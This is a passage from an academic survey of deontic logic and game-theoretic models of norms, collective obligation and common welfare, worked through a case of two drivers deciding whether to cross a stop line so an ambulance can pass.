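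Publicly adopting a plan also changes the choice each member faces. *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* (Tamminga and Duijf, 2017) studies this change and the conditions under which a plan successfully coordinates the members. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that adoption makes the plan common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Each member can then act fully believing that the others will follow it. Anna can therefore ignore the column of the table in which Ben stays. The remaining column gives 6 if she moves and −2 if she stays, so moving is now her only optimal choice.

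If the drivers adopt no plan and both stay, the pair has failed in its duty, but neither driver has failed in an individual duty, and neither has a member obligation to break. Tamminga and Hindriks hold that a person is blameworthy only if they failed to fulfil some obligation, so on their view neither driver is to blame for the blocked ambulance. In his workshop abstract, Duijf calls such a case a responsibility void. The philosopher Virginia Held, whom Tamminga and Hindriks cite, thought that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. On that view, the pair would still be at fault, but for the earlier failure to agree on a plan.

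Two strangers with their windows up may be unable to agree on anything. Tamminga and Hindriks count any random collection of people as a group, but other philosophers require more. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson argue that people have an obligation together only if each can, in the circumstances, see the situation from the group's perspective and has at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. If Ben hasn't heard the siren, he may fail this condition, and then the pair has no duty. In another of the workshop's abstracts, Olivier Roy and Anne Schwenkenbecher discuss shared intentions in "loose groups", whose members cannot communicate reliably. They argue that existing accounts assume the members know either too much or too little about one another, and they propose "pooled knowledge" as the right condition.

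The designer of an artificial system can stipulate who is to blame when a group fails to do what it ought to. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, point out that "group G should achieve φ" leaves open who has to act and who takes the blame. Their notation specifies separately whom the norm addresses, who must act and who is responsible for a violation. These can differ. A school attendance law, for example, addresses children and requires them to go to school, but holds their parents responsible. The notation also separates tasks that members can do individually, such as submitting reviews, from tasks they must do together, such as lifting a table. Making way for the ambulance is a task of the second kind, and the designer would still have to decide whether to fine both drivers when only one refuses to move.

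### Acting on beliefs

Without a plan, dominance gives Anna no guidance, and it ignores how likely Ben is to move. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add probabilities to represent an agent's beliefs. They define a further kind of obligation, under which an agent ought, given its beliefs, to see to it that φ if every action with the highest expected value results in φ.

Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong, and the anaesthetist gives the drug and kills him. The model assigns 1 to giving the drug on an empty stomach, −1 to giving it on a full one and 0 to withholding it. She thinks an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one. The logic then yields three verdicts:

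- By the facts, she ought to have withheld the drug.
- By what she *knew*, she had no obligation either way, since she could not rule out either case and neither action was better in both.
- By what she *believed*, she ought to have given it, because its expected value was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against 0 for withholding it.

The model also represents that, if she had learned about the meal, she would have believed the drug would kill. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take all this as good reason to excuse her.

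Anna's earlier calculation at the junction now implies that she ought to move whenever she believes the chance that Ben will move is above 0.2. This obligation holds even if Ben then stays put and the patient gains nothing. A judge who wants to excuse her for a reasonable but fruitless crossing can therefore cite a formally derived obligation.

The logic takes the probabilities as given, though, so a reckless driver who assumes without grounds that Ben is sure to move gets the same verdict as a careful one who saw him release the brake. The new obligation also applies only to single agents, so it doesn't cover what Anna and Ben ought to do together when they disagree about the chances.

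### What a duty requires the agent to be able to do

"Ought implies can" is the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. It has many readings, and van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, which they wrote for a 2020 conference, formalize ten of them in STIT logic. Several give different answers about whether Anna alone could have a duty to see that the ambulance gets through:

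| What "can" means | Could Anna have this duty? |
|---|---|
| The result is possible at this moment | Yes, since both drivers might move |
| The agent has a choice that guarantees the result | No, since Ben might stay |
| The agent can guarantee the result and can also guarantee its opposite | No, since she can only guarantee the opposite, by staying |

Horty's definition by dominance implies the middle reading. Anna can have a duty to move her own car, but only the pair can have a duty to get the ambulance through. Tamminga and Hindriks prove the matching principle for groups, that whatever a group ought to bring about, it has some joint action that guarantees it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's belief-based obligation is stronger, since it implies that the agent can *knowingly* bring the result about.

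Van Berkel and Lyon show that anyone who accepts the middle reading must accept the weaker one above it, but "ought implies that the agent ought to be able to" is independent of both. Horty's logic allows duties that nobody could break, such as a duty to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Some of the ten readings exclude these by requiring that a violation be possible, which fits the idea that a norm is something agents can break. The ten readings concern only individual agents, so the same survey remains to be done for groups.

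### A ranking from outside

These logics derive every duty from the values of outcomes, which they take as given. For Tamminga and Hindriks, these values represent "a given moral code". Ramírez Abarca and Broersen treat the value of an outcome as a primitive, which might be the agents' total utility, their average utility, or a measure that also depends on how evenly utility is shared among them.

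The choice of rule can reverse the result, even though the definitions and theorems stay the same. Under the rule that ranks outcomes only by their lowest payoff, the pair ought to stay. Anna ought to stay too, because staying does better if Ben stays and no worse if he moves. Somebody therefore has to rank the outcomes, just as somebody had to rank the two norms in input/output logic.

Like the payoff tables, this model contains no norms, so it leaves out the red light, and Anna violates nothing by crossing the line. One could represent the law with a second ranking, in which an outcome is ideal only if nobody crosses. Under that ranking Anna ought to stay, whereas under the ranking by total welfare the pair ought to see to it that both cars move, including hers.

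The theorem that a group's duty never contradicts a member's does not apply to justified violations. Tamminga and Hindriks restrict it to duties that come from one moral code at one moment, because they hold that duties from different codes have no necessary relation to each other. But a justified violation depends on a relation between codes. Anna breaks a rule of one code for a reason that belongs to another, and somebody has to judge that the reason is good enough.

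## Can game theory represent norms and common welfare?

STIT logic takes the group's ranking of outcomes as given. Game theory starts from each person's payoffs, so it can calculate such a ranking once someone chooses a rule for combining those payoffs. But the payoff tables for the junction contained no norms, and game theorists differ about how to represent them. They can model a norm as the pattern of behaviour that players settle into, a restriction on their actions, a reason to expect punishment, or a term in their payoffs. This choice affects whether anyone in the model can break a norm.

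### Norms as equilibria

If a norm is an equilibrium, as in Lewis's account of convention, each person does best by conforming as long as the others do. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues simulated how drivers might arrive at such norms. Cars met at a crossroads on a small grid, and each could go or stop. A car scored 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. A program looked for situations in which the cars needed to coordinate, gave different cars different rules, and recorded how well each rule worked.

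Successful rules then spread from one round to the next:

new share = old share + old share × (the rule's score − the average score)

In one worked example, half the cars follow no rule, which scores 0.25, and half give way to the right, which scores 0.6. Because giving way scores above the average of 0.425, the share of cars doing it rises from 50% to about 59% in one round. A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone follows it, nobody can do better with a different one. In 1,000 simulations of situations where only one of two cars had to stop, the cars settled on "give way to the right" 49% of the time and "give way to the left" 51% of the time, since both rules work equally well as long as the cars agree on one.

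Traffic lights solve a similar problem with a signal. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their actions on signals, and each does best by following their own signal if the others follow theirs. A driver at a red light expects the crossing traffic to have a green one, so she has a selfish reason to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Francesco Guala regards institutions in general as correlated equilibria.

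Making way for the ambulance doesn't fit this account, because each driver does better by staying put, whatever the other driver does. The account also has trouble with violations. If a norm is just the pattern people have settled into, then drivers who all block ambulances have no norm of making way to violate.

### Norms as restrictions on actions

A designer can instead write the rules in advance. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers robots that different people have programmed to move around the same square grid, such as a warehouse floor. One law prevents collisions by sending every robot along a single path that snakes through the whole grid, but a robot may then have to tour the entire floor to reach an adjacent square. A better law adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes and gives priority at crossings to the robot that arrives first.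 If the robots can detect others one square away, they avoid collisions and still take nearly optimal routes.

In the general model, a social law is a set of pairs, each with an action and a condition under which the law forbids it. The designer also picks some important states, called focal states. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is sure to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail this test by forbidding too many actions or by allowing so many that agents obstruct each other. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although Shoham and Tennenholtz identify restrictions that make the problem easier.

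Suppose the ambulance is one of the agents and "at the hospital in time" is one of its focal states. Then a law against crossing on red is not useful. Adding an exception that permits Anna and Ben to cross doesn't help, since they could still lawfully stay. The law has to forbid staying when an ambulance is waiting behind them, which the model allows because a law can forbid doing nothing. The designer can therefore derive the exception from what the ambulance needs to achieve, whereas in input/output logic somebody had to supply it as a priority between two norms.

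However, Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that everyone obeys. Their model gives a forbidden action no next state, so it can't represent what would happen if Anna crossed anyway. These laws are constraints rather than norms that agents can break. If the designer forgets about ambulances, no driver in the model can correct the mistake by breaking the law.

*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* uses restrictions more selectively, to change which equilibria a game has. The designer either creates an equilibrium that has the desired behaviour or eliminates every equilibrium that lacks it, at the lowest cost. If Anna and Ben both care about total welfare, both moving is already an equilibrium, but so is both staying. The designer would have to eliminate the equilibrium in which both stay to make sure that the ambulance gets through.

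### Games over whether to comply

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) represents a system as a set of states with transitions between them, and a normative system as a set of forbidden transitions. Each agent chooses whether to avoid the transitions forbidden to it or ignore the norms. It has a list of goals in order of importance, and its utility is the position of the most important goal that the system guarantees.

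In their running example, two agents want the same resource, and a norm forbids either to hold on to it. These are their gains compared with having no norm:

| | Second agent complies | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The norm is *individually rational*, because every agent is better off if all comply than if none does. But it isn't stable, since an agent that expects the other to comply can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a *Nash implementation* if no agent can gain by defecting while the rest comply. Checking whether a norm has this property is quick, but deciding whether a system has any such norm is NP-complete.

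A norm of making way isn't even individually rational for Anna once she knows that she is a driver, because it lowers her payoff by 2 and gives her nothing. But the agents in these games choose before they enter the system. Suppose Anna, Ben and the patient each have an equal chance of having any of the three roles. If everyone complies, each can expect (10 − 2 − 2)/3 = 2, compared with 0 if nobody does. Someone who never makes way while the others do can expect 10/3, or about 3.3. Before the roles are known, the norm is therefore individually rational but unstable, like the rule about the resource.

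It is also fragile, because a single uncooperative driver at the junction can block the ambulance. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, the same three researchers point out that some members of any real system may not comply.

In these games, an agent can violate norms only by defecting from the whole normative system, so "keep behind the line unless an ambulance is waiting" is not an available strategy. Anna could follow it only if the designer had already written the exception into the norms.

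### The authority as another player

Some authority decides whether to fine Anna, and she can try to predict that decision. *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) formalizes an agent that attributes goals and desires to the normative system, as if it were another agent. In the model, the agent is obliged to do what the system wants it to do. Because the agent can reason about how the system will behave, the model covers many ways an agent can violate a norm while believing it won't be sanctioned.

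Suppose again that an expected fine makes up 1.5 of the 2 that Anna loses by moving. If she believes that the authority wants ambulances to get through, she may predict that it will cancel the fine when it sees the photograph. Her loss is then 0.5. If she gives the patient's gain the same weight as her own losses, she now moves when the chance that Ben will move is above 0.05, instead of 0.2.

Anna would make the same calculation if she thought the camera was broken. A model that contained only the expected fine would not distinguish a driver who hopes to escape notice from one who expects approval. Including the goals attributed to the authority can make that distinction. Crossing under a broken camera to save time only frustrates the authority's goals, while crossing for the ambulance sacrifices one of those goals for another. To call the second violation justified, Anna still needs to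 know which goal the authority ranks higher and whether that ranking is right.

### Norms as terms in the payoff

Anna may also follow a norm because she cares about it. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, makes this part of the definition of a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it too (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may punish a violation.

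On this definition a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who accepted norms of sharing and returning favours but avoided situations in which those norms would apply. They hunted alone so that they wouldn't have to share, and repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help.

Bicchieri also gives a utility function for people who are sensitive to a norm. In simplified notation, it is

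U = π − *k* × L

Here π is the person's ordinary payoff, and *k*, which is zero or more, is their sensitivity to the norm. L is the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone other than the violator, measured against what that person would have had if the violator had complied. If nobody violates the norm, L is 0.

Her example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With a norm of cooperation, that defector has violated the norm and reduced the other player's payoff by 2, so the defector's utility is 4 − 2*k*. If *k* is above 1 for both players, each prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains one.

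Suppose the norm at the junction is to make way for ambulances. The patient has to count as a player, although one with no choices. Otherwise L would be 0, because Ben's payoff doesn't depend on what Anna does. If Ben moves and Anna stays, the patient loses the 10 that Anna's compliance would have brought, and Anna's utility is −10*k*. If she moves too, her utility is −2. So if Anna expects Ben to move, she complies when *k* is above 0.2.

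With *k* at 0.5 for both drivers, their utilities are as follows:

| | Ben stays | Ben moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays** | 0, 0 | −5, −7 |
| **Anna moves** | −7, −5 | −2, −2 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the norm adds a good equilibrium, in which both drivers move. Unlike the players in that game, both drivers prefer the bad equilibrium, in which both stay. If both stay, the norm lowers neither driver's payoff, because neither could have helped the patient alone. Bicchieri mentions that a norm could also regulate the joint behaviour of two players, but she does not develop the idea. If the norm required the *pair* to move, both staying would give each driver −5, so they would prefer to move together.

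Another odd effect of the function is that sensitivity to norms can make a driver more reluctant to risk a useless attempt. If Anna moves and Ben doesn't, Ben violates the norm, and this lowers Anna's utility as well as his. With *k* at 0.5, she will therefore move only if she thinks the chance that Ben will move is above 0.7. Without any norm, the threshold was only 0.2 for an Anna who cared equally about everyone.

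The function also assigns each player at most one required action, given what the others do, so it cannot both forbid Anna to cross and require her to. If the modeller chooses the norm of making way, her crossing counts as compliance, and there is no violation to justify. One could extend the function by giving her a separate sensitivity to the stop-line rule. Because L measures harm to others, blocking the ambulance would then weigh more than crossing an empty road, and nobody would have to rank the two norms first. But the extended model would not explain why a driver waits at an empty junction at three in the morning, because crossing would harm nobody and L would be 0.

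### Can payoff terms explain any behaviour?

The modeller set *k* to 0.5 here. With *k* at 0.1, Anna would have stayed behind the line. Critics can object that such terms fit any behaviour, because the modeller can explain either choice by how sensitive she was to the norm.

Bicchieri replies that her account makes predictions about expectations, which researchers can measure or change separately from behaviour. If people follow a norm only when they have the right expectations, removing those expectations should change what they do.

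The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such test, by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez. The test used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin decide between those two splits. Most participants thought that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see that it had been used. When responders didn't know about the coin, proposers chose the equal split far more often than the coin. When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether a proposer had used it, the most common choice was to keep $8.

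A fixed taste for fairness wouldn't produce this pattern, since the possible splits were the same each time. Fear of rejection might explain some of it, because responders could punish only what they understood. The dictator game removes that fear, since the other person has to accept whatever they get. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber paid participants to guess which actions in dictator games most others would rate as appropriate. They then used these ratings to predict the choices of different participants in several versions of the game.

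Measuring expectations separately answers the objection as it applies to prediction, but inferring Anna's *k* from the choice the model is supposed to explain would not. According to Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, game-theoretic models of social norms assume that players have correct beliefs about what others will do and what they approve of. This assumption is a further difficulty for strangers at a junction, because Anna and Ben have a few seconds and no shared history, so either could easily be wrong about the other.

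Even an accurately measured *k* describes only how much Anna cares. If one driver has a *k* of 0.3 and another has a *k* of 0.1, the function doesn't show which of them cares the right amount. Judging that requires a standard for the group as a whole.

### Adding up or protecting the worst-off

In the earlier table, the sum of the payoffs favoured both drivers moving. The worst-off rule, which compares outcomes only by their lowest payoff, favoured staying because that table left out the patient's condition. The table below adds a starting level for the patient, and both drivers start at 0.

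| | Patient starts at 0: sum | Patient starts at 0: lowest | Patient starts at −10: sum | Patient starts at −10: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither moves** | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| **One moves** | −2 | −2 | −12 | −10 |
| **Both move** | 6 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The sum favours both drivers moving by a margin of 6, whether the patient starts at 0 or at −10. The worst-off rule favours neither moving if the patient starts at 0, and both moving if the patient starts at −10. It switches when the patient's starting level falls below −2, the level of a driver who has moved. A patient who needs an ambulance would realistically start below −2, where the two rules agree.

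Summing people's gains and losses requires a common unit. If one unit on the patient's scale were worth only 0.3 of a driver's, the patient's gain would count as 3, the total for both moving would be −1, and the sum would favour staying. The worst-off rule instead requires comparing how well off different people are.

The utilities in *Normative System Games* allow neither comparison, because they only rank outcomes for each agent. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore say that adding them makes no sense. They instead use Pareto efficiency, which counts an outcome as efficient if no alternative would make everyone better off. This criterion doesn't settle the junction, where the drivers lose by moving. They note that their results would also hold with utilities on a common scale, but somebody would then have to specify the scale.

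### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rankings alone are not enough for a satisfactory general rule. Given at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
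- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting, for example, fails the first condition. Suppose three people rank three routes for an ambulance as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

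Arrow's theorem does not rule out the sum or the worst-off rule, because both use more than rankings. At the junction, Anna and Ben each rank "neither moves" above "both move", and the patient ranks them the other way round. These rankings would be the same if the patient gained only 0.1, so a method that used only rankings would give the same result in both cases. The sum gives 6 in the original case and −3.9 in the other. When payoffs are comparable between people, the sum and the worst-off rule each satisfy the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions.

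The theorem also does not rule out good methods for limited kinds of disagreement. For example, suppose an odd number of people vote on a speed limit, and each person prefers the closer of any two limits on the same side of their favourite. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking.

Game theory can represent common welfare, but only if someone decides how one person's loss compares with another's gain. The comparison is easy when the choice is between saving a life and avoiding a scraped bumper, but a designer whose system has to handle less extreme cases will need to defend it.

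### Making the common good worth choosing

Even when everyone agrees that both drivers should move, moving may not be in each driver's own interest. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider agents who commit to sharing part of their rewards, and measure this gap by the largest share they can keep while the action that is best for the group becomes dominant for each of them. In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, two players who hand over the same share can keep up to half. At that limit, a player who defects against a cooperator gets half of 4, which is no better than the 2 from cooperating.

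The junction is harder because no division of rewards among the three people can make moving strictly dominant for Anna. If Ben stays, she loses 2 by moving and helps nobody, so there is no gain for anyone to share with her. Moving could still become part of an equilibrium. If the patient promised each driver more than 20% of the gain of 10, each would want to move if the other did.

Willis and colleagues study dilemmas in which all the agents gain from cooperating. But in the ambulance case, the drivers gain only if somebody compensates them, and the patient would struggle to negotiate that compensation.

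### Do stable norms have to be good?

The evolutionary rule that made giving way spread in the traffic simulation would eliminate making way for ambulances. Suppose half of all drivers make way, which lowers their payoff by 2, and the others never do. If the payoffs are divided by ten to keep the steps small, the share who make way falls from 50% to 45% in one round and keeps falling. The patient's gain of 10 has no effect, because only the drivers' payoffs determine which behaviour spreads. Even if every driver were sometimes a patient, the result would be the same, since those who never make way would benefit from other people's help just as much as those who do.

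Punishment can stabilise bad norms too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which participants sustained an inefficient norm by punishing each other, and mentions duels and honour killings as practices that can become stable. Bicchieri describes another mechanism, pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately dislike a norm but take everyone else's compliance as evidence of approval. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) defines a set of norms as stable when learning agents' beliefs about which norms are in force converge on that set. That definition depends on belief and compliance, so a harmful norm could satisfy it.

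A norm that looks pointless may still do some good. Sontuoso describes a simulation in which agents gathered berries, including one kind whose poison took effect after a delay. The agents did better in the long run when rewarded for punishing anyone who picked the poisonous kind, and better still when also rewarded for punishing anyone who picked a certain harmless kind. The pointless rule apparently gave them practice at enforcing the useful one. Such results may depend on the details of a model, and Sontuoso warns that in some evolutionary models small parameter changes alter the outcome so much that the predictions are nearly unfalsifiable.

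Game theory can therefore describe a norm as both stable and bad for the group, because it calculates stability and welfare separately. Without that distinction, an agent would have no reason to break a norm for the common good. But stability also limits what one violator can achieve, as Anna would find if she crossed the line alone.

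## How does an agent decide what kind of situation it is in?

The first payoff table for the junction listed only the two drivers, and their best joint action was to stay put. The second table added the patient, which made moving the best joint action. The drivers' options and losses were the same in both tables. The modeller changed only whom to count, and Anna has to decide that herself in a few seconds.

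Most formalisms start after the agent has decided what kind of situation it is in. A game starts from a list of players and their options, STIT logic from the choices open to each agent, and input/output logic from a list of norms and the facts that trigger them. A researcher who knows that the example is about an ambulance will list the right items, but Anna hears a noise behind her and has to work out which facts, roles, norms and options matter.

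### When does a siren count as an order?

If Anna accepts the norm "obey orders to clear the way", she can't apply it until she knows what counts as such an order. A constitutive rule defines this, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Mellema and colleagues give two examples: under Dutch traffic law an electric bike counts as a bike, and pressing "buy" in a web shop counts as accepting the terms of sale. Such rules affect behaviour indirectly, because they determine which obligations and prohibitions apply.

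Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, treat these statements as classifications and distinguish three readings. In simplified form, "X counts as Y in C" can mean:

- **Classification in a context:** every case of X in C is also a case of Y.
- **Classification peculiar to the context:** the same holds, and outside C some cases of X are not cases of Y.
- **Constitutive rule:** the same holds again, and "X counts as Y" is itself one of the rules that define C.

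"An ambulance counts as a vehicle" is true in the first sense only, since ambulances are vehicles everywhere. "A siren counts as an order to clear the way" would be true in the second sense if it held on public roads but not on a film set. To be true in the third sense as well, it has to be one of the rules of the road. If the traffic code said only that a siren counts as an urgent signal and that an urgent signal counts as an order to clear the way, drivers could infer that a siren counts as an order to clear the way, but that would not itself be a rule.

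Whether the siren at the junction counts as an order depends on the country's rules. Under Britain's Highway Code, it counts at most as an order to make way while staying behind the line. If it counted like a police officer's hand signal, Anna could cross without breaking any rule. The Bavarian court mentioned earlier ruled instead on what counts as a red-light offence.

Either classification can remove the conflict between the two norms without anyone ranking them. But a court or legislature may well choose a classification with the ambulance in mind, in which case the definition already reflects a ranking. Classification also determines whether there is any violation to justify. Anna breaks a rule for the patient's sake only if crossing counts as a breach and the siren does not count as permission.

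Some constitutive rules also bring something new into existence. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* contrasts "bikes count as vehicles", which reads like a definition, with "raising a hand during an auction counts as making a bid", which creates a bid. According to the *Revisiting constitutive rules* (2015) slides, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed counts-as in 1996 as a sufficient condition for an institution to create some state of affairs, usually a normative one. The difference would matter if the ambulance crew switched off the siren while waiting. An order created by the siren could remain in force, just as a bid stands after the bidder's hand comes down. If the sound only met the definition of an order, the order would end when the sound stopped.

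A group also has to share the classification. *Social Practices* (Dignum, 2022) defines counts-as in terms of common belief, which is like common knowledge except that the shared belief may be false. If Anna learned to drive in Munich and Ben in London, they may hear the same siren and disagree about what it requires. In all these versions, somebody has to supply the context C. Even with a rule that a siren means nothing on a film set, Anna still has to notice that she has driven onto one.

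### From hearing the siren to predicting Ben

Psychologists study this noticing under the name situation awareness, a term that goes back to military aviation in the First World War. Rauwolf, Balke and De Vos (2013), in *Modelling Normative Awareness*, start from the psychologist Mica Endsley's widely used account, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. They then extend each level to norms. At the junction, the two kinds of awareness might look like this:

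| Level | Awareness of the situation | Awareness of norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | There is a siren, a red light and a car alongside | There is a stop-line rule and a custom of making way |
| **Comprehension** | The ambulance can pass only if both cars move | The rule and the custom conflict here |
| **Projection** | If both cars move, the ambulance will get through | Ben will obey the line unless he sees Anna cross it |

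Rauwolf and colleagues see little use in separating the columns at the first two levels, because norms are part of the environment that an agent perceives and comprehends. At the third level, the agent needs at least a limited theory of mind, because the effect a norm will have depends on what other people believe and want.

The agent also needs to predict how its own action will affect the norm. If a law is valid only because an authority enacted it, Anna's crossing doesn't change the stop-line rule. But a social norm weakens when people break it or let others break it unpunished. Drivers who see Anna cross might conclude that drivers should make way for ambulances, or that obeying the light is optional. The second conclusion could start the chain of copied violations that Yehia and colleagues describe.

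Rauwolf and colleagues reviewed the agent architectures of the time and found none that covered all three levels. BOID, for example, resolves conflicts between an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, but it assumed that the agent already knew every norm. A few systems could recognise new norms, but they mainly evaluated a norm's effects on the agent itself. One system came closest to the third level by letting agents query the effects of their own and others' actions. However, it covered only norms that a designer had specified, and it gave an agent no information unless the agent asked. A driver who has not realised that anything unusual is happening has no reason to ask whether an exception applies.

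Rauwolf and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of models of shared intention. The architectures gave each agent a fixed set of its own goals, so an agent could intend to move its car but could not represent "we intend to let the ambulance through". Rauwolf and colleagues also ask whether designers always need the third level, since ordinary situation awareness may be enough when all the norms are laws written into the system. That seems right for the stop line. It is less convincing for crossing the line to make way, because no law in Britain requires this and it works only if Ben makes way too.

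### What has changed since 2013

Endsley defined team awareness in 1995 as each member knowing what their own responsibilities require, and in 2023 she extended her model to teams of people and AI systems. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness* (2024) still calls for in-depth research on team awareness before engineers can design teams of humans and autonomous machines for appropriate use.

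In agent design, Dignum formalizes social practices, which are familiar ways of doing things that people use to sort situations into kinds. Taking the children to school, for example, has typical resources (a car, a route, school bags), typical activities and a social meaning. When an agent perceives the resources, it expects the activities and expects that the others can carry them out.

Dignum's argument for putting this step first comes from a fault in ordinary agent programs. Suppose a program has two rules for getting children to school:

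1. If there was frost, start the car from an external power supply and then drive.
2. Otherwise, put the children in the car and drive.

The program tries the rules in order. On a frosty morning when the cable can't be attached, the first rule fails, so the program moves to the second, which puts the children in a car that won't start. Adding "no frost" as a condition on the second rule leaves the program with no plan. The problem is that "frost" both identifies the situation and serves as a precondition of a plan. Dignum separates these roles by having the agent first identify the context and then choose among that context's rules.

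If Anna were built this way, she would switch from treating the scene as "waiting at a light" to treating it as "making way for an ambulance", and so expect Ben to move. But Dignum takes the set of practices as given and fixed, so in a city where drivers have no practice of crossing the line for ambulances, Anna would have no such practice to switch to.

### The same norm from different seats

People who recognise the same norm may each attend only to the part that affects them. Kammler's (2025) doctoral thesis on simulations for policymakers, *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations*, gives the example of a limit on the number of guests in a restaurant, which means lost income for the owner and a smaller chance of a table for a guest. A cyclist may pay no attention to a new speed limit, while one driver obeys it, another leaves home earlier to make up the time, and a third speeds anyway.

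Kammler defines a perspective by four components: a person's needs, the actions available to them, the social uses they see in objects, and the order in which they rank values such as security and benevolence. Each need works like a leaking water tank, with a level and a threshold between 0 and 1. If a person's need for safety has a threshold of 0.7 and a level of 0.5, its urgency is 0.2. Once the level passes the threshold, the urgency is zero. The simulation stores each norm as a separate object that lists, among other things, who must obey it, the penalty for breaking it and the needs it harms. An agent can then work out how the norm affects its own needs and decide whether to obey it, find a way around it or break it.

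Kammler also argues against adding norms to an agent as a separate module, because norms help determine what situation the agent is in. In the thesis's example, a module that makes an agent stop at red lights works on most days, but it ignores context, so it may keep enforcing the rule in an emergency. Anna's case shows how hard it can be to identify the situation, since the red light is a sign that she is in a situation for waiting and the siren is a sign that she is not.

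This gives Anna a better way to think about Ben, who may see the stop-line rule mainly as a threat to his licence. It accounts less well for the patient, whose gain affects an agent's choice only through the agent's own needs, or through its values, which decide between actions that satisfy those needs equally well. When obeying and violating a norm are equally attractive, Kammler's agents obey, so even a benevolent driver would stay behind the line if exactly undecided. That assumption is reasonable for predicting how people respond to a policy, the thesis's purpose, but it doesn't tell an agent when to look beyond its own needs.

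### Asking what "we" should do

To explain the shared standpoint that Rauwolf and colleagues found missing from agent architectures, the economist Michael Bacharach (2006), in *Beyond Individual Choice*, proposed revising game theory so that players can think as teams. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that a frame, in this theory, is the set of concepts a player uses to think about the situation. A player whose frame contains the concept "we" can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She then finds the combination of actions that best serves the team's objective and does her part in it.

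In their lecture slides *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, Pacuit and Roy (2010) compare individual and team reasoning using two colleagues in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can work hard or do the minimum. One colleague could reason that he is better off doing the minimum whatever the other does, so he should do the minimum. He could also reason that they are a team and that the best option for the team is for both to work hard, so he should work hard. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the individual or the team is choosing.

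Changing the unit from "I" to "we" does more than making each player unselfish. Two unselfish drivers who each ask "What should I do?" still face the two equilibria described earlier, with no reason to expect one over the other. If each asks "What should we do?" and both know that the other is asking it too, they conclude that both should move, because that gives the highest total, 6. Gold reports Bacharach's proof that the best team plan is always an equilibrium among individuals who share the team's goal, although some of their equilibria are not best plans.

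Anna can't be sure that Ben is thinking this way. Let *w* be the probability that a driver reasons as a team member, independently of the other driver, and suppose that a driver who doesn't will stay. If the team's plan is that both move, there are three possibilities:

| Drivers reasoning as team members | Probability | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both | *w*² | 6 |
| One | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | −2 |
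| Neither | (1 − *w*)² | 0 |

The expected welfare of the plan is therefore

6*w*² − 4*w*(1 − *w*) = 10*w*² − 4*w*

The plan for both drivers to stay is worth 0. The plan for both to move is worth −0.3 when *w* is 0.3, 0.5 when *w* is 0.5, and 3.2 when *w* is 0.8. Moving together is better than staying when *w* is above 0.4. A plan for only one driver to move is worth −2*w*, which is never better than staying.

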